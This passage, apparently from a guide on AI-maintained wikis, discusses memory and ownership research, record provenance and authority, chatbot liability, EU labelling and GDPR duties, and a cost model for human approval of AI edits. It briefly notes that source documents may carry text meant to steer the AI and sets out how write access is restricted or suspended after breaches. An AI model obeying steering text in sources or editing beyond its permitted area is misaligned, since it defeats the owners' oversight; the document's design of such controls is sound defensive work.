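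*Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025) describes an experiment in which high school students studied a text and were tested three days later. Some took notes, some took notes and could also ask a chatbot questions, and some only used the chatbot. Both note-taking groups did better than the chatbot-only group. So having the chatbot didn't cancel the benefit of taking notes, but we don't know whether it reduced that benefit, because nobody compared the two note-taking groups with each other.

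People who know a subject well, such as the owner of a specialist wiki, can also understand less when they read an AI's summary in place of the source. Alam cites a study by Etkin and colleagues in which readers who already understood a topic did worse on comprehension tests with AI summaries than with the original text. The summaries had left out contextual detail that skilled readers use.

Other results are more favourable to AI. In *Easy Come, Easy Go?* (2024), people who learned with a chatbot picked up more concepts than people who learned from books. Two weeks later, their lead on the tests had shrunk, and the two groups scored about the same on the separate modules. The book readers may have retained a larger share of what they learned, but the chatbot users did not end up behind them.

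Research on schoolwork more broadly is mixed too. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) cite large studies in which students did better with AI and then worse when they had to work without it. They also cite a study of a large American university that found no significant effect of ChatGPT's arrival on grades, and caution that publication bias makes any overall verdict premature. Exams without AI are harsher than most jobs, where people can usually look things up.

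### What adults remember

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested 184 British and American adults with an average age of 40. The participants thought up solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, then wrote a sentence explaining each one. They had a chatbot's help with half the ideas and half the sentences. About a week later they saw the sentences again, mixed with some they had never seen, and said which they remembered and where the ideas had come from.

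| Who had the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Remembered working on it | Right about who had the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | about 98% | 92.4% |
| AI | Person | 97.3% | 37.7% |
| Person | AI | 94.7% | 64.0% |
| AI | AI | 87.9% | 79.3% |

When people had put an AI's idea into their own words, they identified its origin correctly less often than chance, and they overestimated how well they had done. They usually remembered the idea as their own, perhaps partly because they saw only the sentence during the test, recognised their own style, and assumed the idea was theirs too. Someone rereading an old note is in the same position.

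This complicates the advice to rewrite AI drafts before moving them into a clean vault. Rewriting makes a person read the draft, and the table suggests that she will remember it well. But a month later she may mistake the AI's idea for her own conclusion and give it more weight than she would give an AI's suggestion. A separate vault doesn't prevent this, because she moved the idea there herself. The rewritten note needs a line recording where the idea came from, added on the day she writes it.

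Kewenig and colleagues at Microsoft Research studied whether the way people direct an AI affects what they remember. They asked 297 American workers, recruited online, to write two business briefs with AI. For the first brief, about half used a "scaffold", a set of on-screen questions about their goals, their readers and the parts of the task, which they went through before the AI wrote a draft. The others used an ordinary chat window. Nobody had the scaffold for the second brief.

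Three days later, the researchers asked participants what each brief had been about. Of the people who had used the ordinary chat window, 45.6% could name the topic of the first brief, compared with 64.6% of those who had used the scaffold. For the second brief, the figures were 38.0% and 54.4%. The quality of the writing differed by only 0.09 points on a scale from 1 to 4.

These results are shaky. Only 159 people answered the follow-up questions, and the data fit anything from a small benefit to a large one. The scaffold group had also spent 28 minutes on the first brief, against 16 for the others, so they may have remembered it better because they worked on it longer. The second brief doesn't rule this out, even though both groups spent about 11 minutes on it, because answers got credit for naming either topic in either place. Someone who remembered only the first brief could therefore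 score on both. The study also had no group that wrote without AI, so it can't show how much less people remember when they use it. It does suggest that people can produce a competent document with AI and, three days later, be unable to say what it was about.

Neither experiment followed people in their own jobs. An employee who writes a page about a system she runs every day has far more reason to remember what she wrote than a paid participant writing about an imaginary client.

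### What people want from notes of their own

The Obsidian users whom Ferreira and colleagues interviewed wrote notes for their future selves. One adds tags for "future me" and tries "to be nice to him". Another links a note to the chat discussion behind it when he thinks he will forget what he meant. A third labels notes as evidence, conclusions or definitions. When one of them can't quite remember a concept he has seen before, he may write a note explaining it in his own words. The researchers didn't ask about AI, and seven computer scientists at one laboratory don't represent note-takers in general. But an AI would struggle to do some of this for them, because even if it wrote a good definition of a concept, it wouldn't know which part the user keeps forgetting.

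The interview participants wanted to create their own structure, but Ferreira and colleagues note that a blank page can overwhelm some people, which is an argument for offering help. An AI that proposes a few folders and lets the person change them would suit the participants' wish for their own structure better than one that reorganises everything overnight.

Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe one task they had done with AI that felt like their own work and one that didn't. The 52 complete answers came mostly from well-educated, heavy users of AI, so the survey is more useful for suggesting why people feel ownership than for showing how common each reason is. People felt that the work was theirs when they had led it, gone back and forth with the AI or rewritten the result, and felt less ownership when they had only approved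 the AI's output. One wrote, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." Another didn't understand the code an AI had written, felt no responsibility for it, and expected to be annoyed if it ever needed fixing.

People's feeling of ownership didn't depend on being able to do the work alone. For the task that felt like theirs, only 42% were sure they could have done it without AI, compared with 63% for the task that didn't. A person could therefore feel that an AI-written wiki is hers if she decides what it is for and argues with its conclusions. But that feeling is a poor guide to who thought of what. Rewriting a text makes people feel that it is theirs, and in Zindulka and colleagues' experiment, putting an AI's idea into their own words led people to forget where it came from.

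### Whether a notebook can be part of the mind

Ferreira and colleagues also cite a philosophical argument that gives notes a more important role. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as other people believe it before they recall the address. On this view, the notebook is part of his mind because it serves as his memory. They point to four features that make it so.

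1. Otto relies on the notebook constantly and rarely acts without it when it could help.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He accepts what he finds there automatically.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

They are less sure that the fourth is necessary, since people may pick up some beliefs without ever considering them.

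An AI-written page that its owner has never read fails the fourth condition. She may have chosen the source, but deciding that an article is worth keeping doesn't mean agreeing with a summary of it. Endorsing the AI as a reliable writer isn't enough either, because people trust good encyclopedias in the same way, and nobody would say they already believe the articles they haven't opened. A page she never consults also fails the first condition.

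If the fourth condition isn't necessary, pages the owner has never read could count as part of her mind, as long as she consults her wiki as constantly as Otto consults his notebook and believes whatever she finds there. The AI's mistakes could then count as part of her mind too. If an AI changed 53rd Street to 63rd in Otto's notebook overnight, he would walk to the wrong place without hesitating. He accepts what is in the notebook automatically, which lets it work as a memory but also stops him from catching the error.

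Newton checks the original sources before he uses a claim from his wiki, so the wiki doesn't meet the third condition. He uses it as a reference work, which is safer for an AI to edit. People who want their notes to serve as memory have more reason to read each page before relying on it, and to review later changes to pages they have already accepted.

### Whether staff can still judge what they no longer write

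Somebody has to be able to tell when a company handbook is wrong, even if the handbook isn't part of anyone's mind. Shaw and Nave cite a study by Budzyń and colleagues which suggests that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI recommendations during colonoscopies can become worse at finding problems without AI. The study was observational, so something else may explain the decline. Kewenig and colleagues describe a report from another high-stakes workplace, where early gains from AI hid a decline in expert judgement that people noticed only later.

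In both cases the experts used AI for the work itself, whereas an AI that maintains a handbook takes over only the writing. A support worker who applies the refund rules 30 times a day will still know them, whoever wrote the page. People are more likely to forget procedures they seldom carry out, such as restoring a database from a backup. Revising the page may be the only time in a year that anyone thinks through the steps. If an AI revises it instead, people may not think about them until an engineer needs them during an outage.

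New staff can also lose a way to learn the business. When beginners draft articles for experienced colleagues to correct, as in Knowledge-Centered Service, the work trains future reviewers. A company that gives all the drafting to an AI saves the beginners' time but loses that training. It may not notice for years, because its current reviewers learned the business while people still wrote the handbook.

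A company could plant errors in its procedures every year and count recent hires' results separately, which would give an early warning if people who have never written a procedure catch fewer mistakes. For rare procedures, a rehearsal is more useful. When an engineer restores a test database by following the page, she finds out whether the instructions work, and her manager finds out whether she understands them well enough to cope when a step fails.

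### Pages that nobody needs to learn

A good reply to much of this is that most reference material was never meant to be learned. No one is worse off for not knowing the hotel limit for Lisbon by heart, as long as the travel-expenses page is right. Almost all the value of such a page comes from having it available. The tasks that people disowned in Wei and colleagues' survey were often of this kind, such as routine emails, lookups and formatting, and some respondents would have preferred not to do them at all.

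People can learn from AI-written text, too. Kewenig and colleagues cite an experiment in which people practised writing cover letters with an AI tool that showed them good examples. They put in less effort while practising, but later wrote better letters on their own than people who had searched the web or received personal feedback from editors. Alam cites research in which students improved more at critical thinking when their teachers gave the simpler writing tasks to AI, leaving the students more attention for analysis and revision. That result supports Karpathy's hope that people will use the time they save on bookkeeping to think, although the teachers had planned the lessons to make sure the students did.

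The reply is weaker for knowledge that people need when the page isn't open, for instance to argue a point in a meeting, notice that a new result is odd or review what the AI has written. In those cases, people may keep much of the benefit if they do some of the thinking before turning to the AI. In one experiment that Kewenig and colleagues describe, students who had to come up with ideas before consulting an AI did no better at first, but gained the most on a later task without AI. In another, people who began a piece of work without AI remembered more of the material and thought about it more critically, provided they had enough time. Alam describes a small essay-writing study in which people who first worked unaided and then used ChatGPT outperformed those who used it throughout.

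A researcher who keeps a wiki could write three or four sentences about each important paper before the AI processes it, saying what she thinks the paper shows and which of her notes it contradicts. The AI can then write the summary, add the links and update the index. If its summary disagrees with her sentences, either she or the AI has misread something, and she has a reason to open the paper again. Writing the sentences takes a few minutes, and she can skip it for sources she only wants to be able to find.

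The main difficulty is getting people to keep it up. The workers who used the scaffold wrote slightly better briefs, but they rated the AI less helpful and the work more demanding than the other workers did. On the second brief, 119 of the 297 participants pasted in large parts of the task description as their prompt, despite the chance of a bonus for good work. Someone with 20 unread articles and an AI that can process them all in a morning will also be tempted to hand over the work.

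She should also save her sentences before the AI expands on them. In Zindulka and colleagues' experiment, people who had an idea and let a chatbot write it up were wrong more than a third of the time about whose idea it was.

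## Who answers for an AI-written page, and how to set its write access

A sentence in a company wiki may combine an AI's idea, an employee's wording and a colleague's approval, and a month later neither person may remember who contributed what. If the sentence is wrong, someone still has to explain it, correct it and deal with whoever relied on it. The AI that maintains the wiki can help trace where the sentence came from, but a company can't hold it responsible as it can an employee. A person therefore has to answer for the page, and that person needs the records and authority to do so.

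### What a page owner needs

Naming an owner at the top of a page achieves little unless that person knows the subject, has time for the page and can overrule the AI. If the head of support owns the refund policy but only an engineer can restore an older version, she answers for text she can't change. The company also has to name a successor when an owner leaves, or the pages will go unmaintained, like those on the ATLAS wiki that lost their only maintainers.

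She also needs provenance for each claim. A list of five sources at the bottom of the refund page doesn't show which one sets the limit at $200. A useful entry for the sentence stating that limit would give the clause in the terms of sale, the date of that version, the model that wrote the sentence and the person who approved it. Showing all this after every sentence would make the page unreadable, so the software can keep the entries in a separate file and display them when a reader selects a sentence. Amounts, dates and conditions need these entries most, and a short note beside the most important of these details also helps protect them from the next rewrite.

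The change log shows how the page reached its present state. It should record what the approver had open when she decided, and the AI should be able to add entries but never edit them. After a mass rewrite, Grokipedia's log listed accepted edits as rejected, so each entry also has to keep a copy of the passage it refers to.

To undo a mistake, the owner needs the old text and a list of everything that used the wrong version, including anything outside the wiki. If a customer chatbot answers from the refund page, restoring the page corrects its future answers, but someone may still have to write to the customers who were already given wrong ones.

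Readers often notice an error first. If a support worker finds that a customer's contract contradicts a sentence on the page, she needs a button that sends the sentence to its owner and a date by which she will get a reply. Meanwhile, the page can mark the sentence as disputed. The AI can group duplicate objections and look up the sources, but only a person should be able to close an objection. Grokipedia left those decisions to its AI, and thousands of suggestions went unanswered.

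### Why a record needs its authority stored with it

People can use these records to see what happened to a page. An AI answering a question usually reads only the page, so the page itself also needs to show whether its text is in force.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, which include any AI that maintains a wiki. It points out that stored information can do more than inform an agent. For example, a saved preference can fix a tool's settings, and a months-old summary can override newer evidence because the search ranks it higher. The survey uses "authority" for whatever permits a record to influence an action.

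Suppose the company's refund policy requires a manager's approval for refunds above $200, and the minutes of a meeting contain a proposal to raise the limit to $800. A search for "refund limit" returns both passages. If the minutes simply read "refunds above $800 need a manager's approval", nothing in the wording shows that this was only a proposal. Ding and colleagues describe each stored item by six properties, which for the sentence in the policy could look like this:

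| Property | Question | Entry for the $200 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | What permits it to influence an action? | The head of support approved it on 4 May and has not withdrawn it |
| Scope | For whom and for what does it hold? | Online orders from Canadian customers |
| Mutability | Can anyone revise, replace or lock it? | The AI may propose changes; the head of support decides |
| Provenance | Where did it come from? | Section 4 of the terms of sale, version 7, and the model that wrote the sentence |
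| Recoverability | Can the company reverse its effects? | The previous text, and a list of the pages and replies that used this one |
| Actionability | Is it background or something to carry out? | A rule that support staff apply |

The sentence in the minutes would have no approval in its first row, so an AI could mention the proposal but not apply it. If the AI copies a sentence to another page, it has to copy these entries too, or the proposal can be mistaken for a rule.

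Ding and colleagues set conditions that such entries should satisfy. A record may influence an action only while its authority is current, so once the head of support withdraws the policy, the $200 limit stops applying wherever it appears, even before anyone deletes the text. A change may narrow a record's scope but never silently widen it, so an AI that shortens the page can't drop "from Canadian customers". They also want stronger guarantees for records that an agent can carry out than for background notes, because an agent following a wrong instruction could issue 50 refunds overnight, not just mislead a reader.

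Sources can contain text meant to steer the AI, so a document must never grant permissions. The approval software should fill in the authority entry from a person's decision, and the AI should not be able to write to that entry.

Only 72 of the 435 works dealt with authority, the fewest for any of the six properties, while 160 dealt with mutability. Only 27 covered rolling back a bad record and its effects. Ding and colleagues say their collection is not a complete census, and research papers may neglect permissions that commercial products handle. They argue that controls are necessary wherever an agent keeps information that has consequences. That includes a refund policy but rarely a private reading list. They are responding to the objection that the neglect is sensible because much of what agents store is disposable and many agents serve one trusted user.

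### What a company owes its customers

Courts have begun to hear cases against companies whose software gave customers wrong information. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked two flights and applied within the week, but Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

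Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the company was "responsible for all the information on its website", whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. On that reasoning, a company would be responsible for a wrong refund policy on its public help pages even if an AI wrote it.

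The chatbot's answer had linked to the page with the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Provenance links help an owner find and correct errors, but a link to the right contract may not protect the company if the sentence above the link is wrong.

The legal test was whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make sure its statements were accurate and not misleading. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. A company that can show who checked a policy, and against which document, has some evidence of care.

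This decision carries limited weight. Lerners' *It was my chatbot not me* notes that the tribunal hears claims of up to $5,000 and that other courts don't have to follow its decisions. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* adds that the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI at all. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never submitted them, so a company that does submit its terms might have more success with a disclaimer. Still, the reasoning doesn't depend on how the chatbot worked, so it is easy to apply to AI-written pages.

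Customers don't see an internal wiki, but a support worker may read its refund page to one over the phone. The company has then made that statement to the customer, whether a person or an AI wrote the page.

### When the EU requires a label

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 50 AI Act*, requires an organisation to disclose that AI generated or altered a text if it publishes the text to inform the public "on matters of public interest". The organisation doesn't have to disclose this if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

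The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, and text generated before then needs no label. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but EdLaw's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* shows that the amended text keeps both the duty and its exception. A later deadline of 2 December covers only companies that must build machine-readable marks into older AI systems, so it doesn't apply to a company that only publishes AI text. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, although authorities can consider a small company's size.

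The European Commission (2026), in its guidelines on the article, treats text as published only if a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can read it. Documents on an internal company network don't count. Matters of public interest include health, consumer safety and politics, while ordinary product descriptions fall outside the rule. A public refund policy probably does too, but a help page about whether a device is safe for children could well be covered.

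The exception requires someone with relevant knowledge to examine the substance of the text, including by checking the facts. The Commission says that spelling checks, automated reviews and cursory approval are not enough. In one of its examples of inadequate review, a second AI reviews and edits an article before a person skims the grammar.

If an AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies. For a page on device safety, the company must therefore either let the AI edit freely and label the page, or require a proper review of each substantive change and leave the label off. Adding a safety warning is clearly a substantive change, but repairing a broken link probably isn't.

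Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for publication, which a person or the company can hold. The Commission wants readers to find the responsible party's name and contact details easily. An employee who uses AI under the company's instructions doesn't take on the company's separate duties as a user of the system. So the page owner answers to her colleagues for the page's quality, but naming her as owner doesn't transfer the company's legal duties to her.

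### Pages about people

The AI Act's labelling rule does not apply to an internal wiki, but data protection law does. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the GDPR, covers personal data that an organisation processes by automated means, including a wiki page about an employee. The organisation must keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay.

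*Accuracy, suitability and quality of data in processing personal data*, guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), applies the accuracy rule to the data a system produces as well as the data it receives. How accurate and current the data must be depends on what they are for. An old job title may be fine in the minutes of a 2023 meeting, because the minutes describe that meeting, but it is a problem in the current list of people who can approve payments.

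A notice that AI wrote a page and may have made mistakes doesn't satisfy the GDPR's accuracy rule. ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can't be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance* reports that a task force of European regulators reached this conclusion about OpenAI's warnings to ChatGPT users. The warnings helped people interpret the output but didn't make it accurate.

The GDPR's right to rectification also lets the people described on a page have inaccurate data corrected "without undue delay" and incomplete data completed, for example by adding a statement of their own (*Article 16*, 2020). If an AI working from meeting notes writes that a project was "delayed by Ana" when a supplier caused the delay, Ana can ask for a correction. The AI could restore the mistake if it later rebuilds the page from the same notes, so the correction has to go into the wiki as a source with more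 authority than the notes.

EdLaw's *Principles relating to processing of personal data* states that an organisation must be able to demonstrate its compliance, so provenance and a change log serve a legal purpose as well as a practical one. Under the GDPR's preamble, an organisation should compensate people for damage from unlawful processing unless it proves it was in no way responsible. The preamble also lets countries and collective agreements set further rules for employee data, so a company has to check its national law too.

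Purely personal or household use, such as a diary about friends, is exempt from data protection law. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *What is the household exemption?* explains that the exemption ends when someone uses the data for professional or commercial activity or makes them public. A freelance consultant's private vault is therefore not exempt if it contains notes on her clients' staff.

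| Rule | Private notebook | Internal wiki | Public page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care over statements to customers (*Moffatt*) | No | Indirectly, when staff or software pass the content on | Yes |
| Label for AI text, Article 50(4) | No | No | Only on matters of public interest, and not after proper review under editorial responsibility |
| Accuracy of personal data (GDPR) | Only if the notes serve work or become public | Yes | Yes |

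### When approval is worth its cost

For most pages, the law lets the company decide whether a person must approve a change before it takes effect. The company can use a simple calculation to make that choice. Let p be the chance that the change is wrong, d the share of errors the reviewer catches, h the harm an error would do if published, and c the cost of one review.

Without an approval gate, the expected harm is p × h. With one, the errors that the reviewer misses still get through, so the company bears p × (1 − d) × h plus the cost of the review. The gate is worthwhile if the second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

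p × d × h > c

The table assumes that 2% of changes are wrong, the reviewer catches 70% of the errors, and a review costs $2. The amounts for harm are illustrative. $2,000 is plausible for an error in a refund policy, because three claims the size of Moffatt's damages would cost nearly 2,000 Canadian dollars.

| Change | Harm if wrong (h) | Expected saving (p × d × h) | Approval first? |
|---|---|---|---|
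| Link fix | $5 | $0.07 | No |
| Summary update | $100 | $1.40 | No |
| Internal procedure | $1,000 | $14 | Yes |
| Refund policy | $2,000 | $28 | Yes |

With these values, approval is worthwhile when an error would cost more than about $143 (2 ÷ 0.014). The harm from an error is a rough guess, but the decision is often clear anyway. The answers for the link fix and the refund policy stay the same even if the guesses are off by a factor of five in either direction, though the answer for the summary could change.

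The quality of a review also depends on its cost. At $60 an hour, $2 pays for two minutes, and a reviewer with so little time may catch far fewer than 70% of errors. A ten-minute check costs $10 and is still worth it for the procedure and the refund policy, even if it catches only the assumed 70%.

The formula compares approval before publication with no review. Reviewing a change soon after publication costs the same as approval and avoids the wait, so approval has to prevent enough additional harm to justify the wait. If half the harm from a wrong refund policy would occur before a later review, approval prevents $14 more harm on average than later review (half of $28). If leaving the old policy up during the wait would cost more than $14 on average, the change should go live before it is reviewed.

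### What the calculation leaves out

People tend to estimate the harm from a typical mistake, which leaves out rare disasters. Suppose a wrong change to the backup procedure usually wastes $50 of an engineer's time, but one in a thousand loses customer data and costs $500,000. With h = $50, approval saves only $0.70. The true average is about $550 (0.999 × $50 + 0.001 × $500,000), which raises the saving to $7.70 and justifies requiring approval. Even a correct average can understate the problem, because a company of 40 people may not survive a $500,000 loss. Changes that could ruin the company should need approval even if the disaster seems very unlikely.

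The formula also treats each review separately, although every extra request makes the reviewer less attentive to the others. Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more requests. With d = 0.05, checking the refund policy saves $2, the same as the assumed cost of the review. The formula would then hardly justify requiring approval, although the policy is as risky as before. The company should shorten the reviewer's queue, or stop the AI from changing that page until someone has time to check its work.

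Some duties also don't depend on cost. The GDPR requires reasonable steps to keep data about an employee accurate, even when approval fails the test. For example, if a wrong statement about an employee would cost the company $20, approval saves only $0.28, but the employee bears most of the harm. Similarly, a public page on health needs review to go without a label, whatever the review saves the company. The company should settle these cases first and use the formula for the rest.

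### An allocation for a company of 40 people

One example is a software company with 40 employees, a support desk and one wiki. Its operations manager looks after the wiki part-time. The levels in the table come from the ladder of write authority, which runs from 1 (read only) to 6 (change with no routine review).

| Content | What the AI may do | Owner | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Read only (1) | Whoever added the document | None, because file permissions block any change |
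| Links and indexes | Change with no routine review (6) | Operations manager | A script tests every link, and she looks at five changes a week |
| Summaries | Change with later review (5) | A named member of the team that uses the page | Ten random changes a week, each against its source |
| Procedures | Change after approval (4) | Someone who carries out the procedure | Every change, plus a yearly rehearsal of the rare ones |
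| Customer policies | Change after approval (4) | Head of support | Every change, against the contract, within one working day |
| Decision records | Draft in a separate area (3) | Whoever made the decision | The owner corrects the draft, adds the reasons and publishes it |
| Pages about people | Suggest (2) | Office manager | She checks the evidence and makes the change herself |

The owner of a source can't change what the document says, but she is responsible for deciding whether it belongs in the wiki and for knowing whether a newer version has replaced it. Even an accurate summary of last year's contract will mislead readers if the terms have since changed.

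The AI may patch a summary without asking, but it needs approval to merge, split, delete or fully rewrite any page. Summaries should link to the refund policy instead of repeating its limits. A wrong limit would do as much harm in a summary as in the policy, and nobody would have approved it. Saved answers can follow the rules for summaries if they cite original sources. Otherwise they stay in the draft area.

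The company checks the ten-change sample to find out whether the error rate is still near 2%, since every other decision about summaries depends on that figure. The sample wouldn't pay for itself through the mistakes it catches, because checking a summary against its source for five minutes costs $5, while the expected saving is $1.40.

Decision records get a lower level than procedures because the AI often lacks the most important part, the reasons, which people may never have written down. The person who made the decision has to add them while she still remembers them. After publication, neither she nor the AI changes the record. If the company reverses the decision, she writes a new record and links it to the old one, so colleagues can still see what people believed at the time.

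The last row of the table covers more than staff profiles, because people's names appear throughout a wiki. The AI may list who attended a meeting, but any sentence that judges someone's work, health or conduct goes to the office manager as a suggestion, whichever page it is for. She should first ask whether the wiki needs the sentence. Only the operations manager can change the rules file and the permissions, but the AI can propose changes.

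Suppose the AI proposes or makes 101 changes in a week. The table shows what they would require from reviewers.

| Content | Changes | Reviewed | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links and indexes | 60 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Summaries | 30 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Procedures | 6 | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| Customer policies | 2 | 2 | 15 | 30 |
| Decision records | 2 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Pages about people | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

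That comes to just under three hours, shared among several owners. Spending five minutes on each of the 101 changes would take almost eight and a half hours, but the refund policy would get only a third of the time it gets here. Only the head of support can approve changes to the customer policies, so she needs a deputy who can do it when she is away.

### A version for one person

A private notebook needs much less. Its owner answers for everything in it, and she is usually the only one who suffers from a mistake. Three areas are enough:

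- Sources, which the AI can read but not change.
- AI pages, which it can change freely. She checks a claim against its source before she uses it for anything important.
- Her own notes, where the AI can only suggest. When she adopts one of its ideas, she adds a line with the date and where the idea came from.

She should keep the whole notebook in git or a similar system so that she can undo a night of bad edits by the AI. Few pages would need approval under the cost rule, but a list of medicines or a record of tax deadlines would, because one wrong number could be expensive or dangerous. If she starts using the notebook for clients or shares it with colleagues, the company's rules should apply to the affected pages. She may not notice that different rules now apply, since the files look the same as they did when only she read them.

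### When to raise or lower the AI's authority

A permission should specify the kind of change, the pages, the model, the version of the rules file and an end date. For example, the operations manager might let one model patch summaries until 31 December. If nobody renews the permission, the software goes back to requiring approval. This applies Ding and colleagues' condition about current authority to the AI's own rights, and it makes someone look at the evidence at least occasionally.

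Good results can justify giving the AI more freedom. If the true error rate for summaries fell from 2% to 0.5%, approval would be worthwhile only where a mistake costs more than about $571, instead of $143. But the company would need roughly 600 checked changes without a serious error to be reasonably sure the rate was no higher than 0.5%. At ten changes a week, that would take more than a year. Testing the AI on saved past changes would be faster, provided they resemble the current work.

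The company should lower the AI's authority as soon as the model changes, even if the new model does better on public tests. Summaries would drop from level 5 to level 4, and procedures from level 4 to level 3, until the new model had passed the saved tests. The company should do the same after a substantial change to the rules file or the editing tools. If the provider can replace the model without notice, the company should ask for a fixed version or keep the AI at a level where a person sees its changes first.

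Write access should depend as much on the people overseeing the AI as on the AI itself. When a page loses its owner, the AI should only suggest changes until someone else takes over, because nobody is accountable for the result. If tests with planted errors show that a reviewer now catches a third of mistakes instead of 70%, her approvals no longer justify giving the AI as much write access. A growing review queue is an earlier sign of the same problem, and the AI should process fewer sources until she catches up.

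A page can also become more dangerous without any edit. An internal summary of the warranty terms may be harmless at level 5 while three engineers use it. If the company then connects a customer chatbot to the wiki, the summary becomes a statement to customers, and the next wrong edit could reach hundreds of them. Anyone who connects a new reader or agent to the wiki should therefore first have to get approval from the owners of the affected pages.

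The AI should lose write access as soon as it commits a serious breach, such as editing a page outside its area. An edit like that means the permissions have failed, even if the AI's error rate elsewhere is low. Any page owner should be able to suspend the AI's access to her own pages immediately. To restore or widen that access, she should need the operations manager's agreement and a record of what has changed since the breach.
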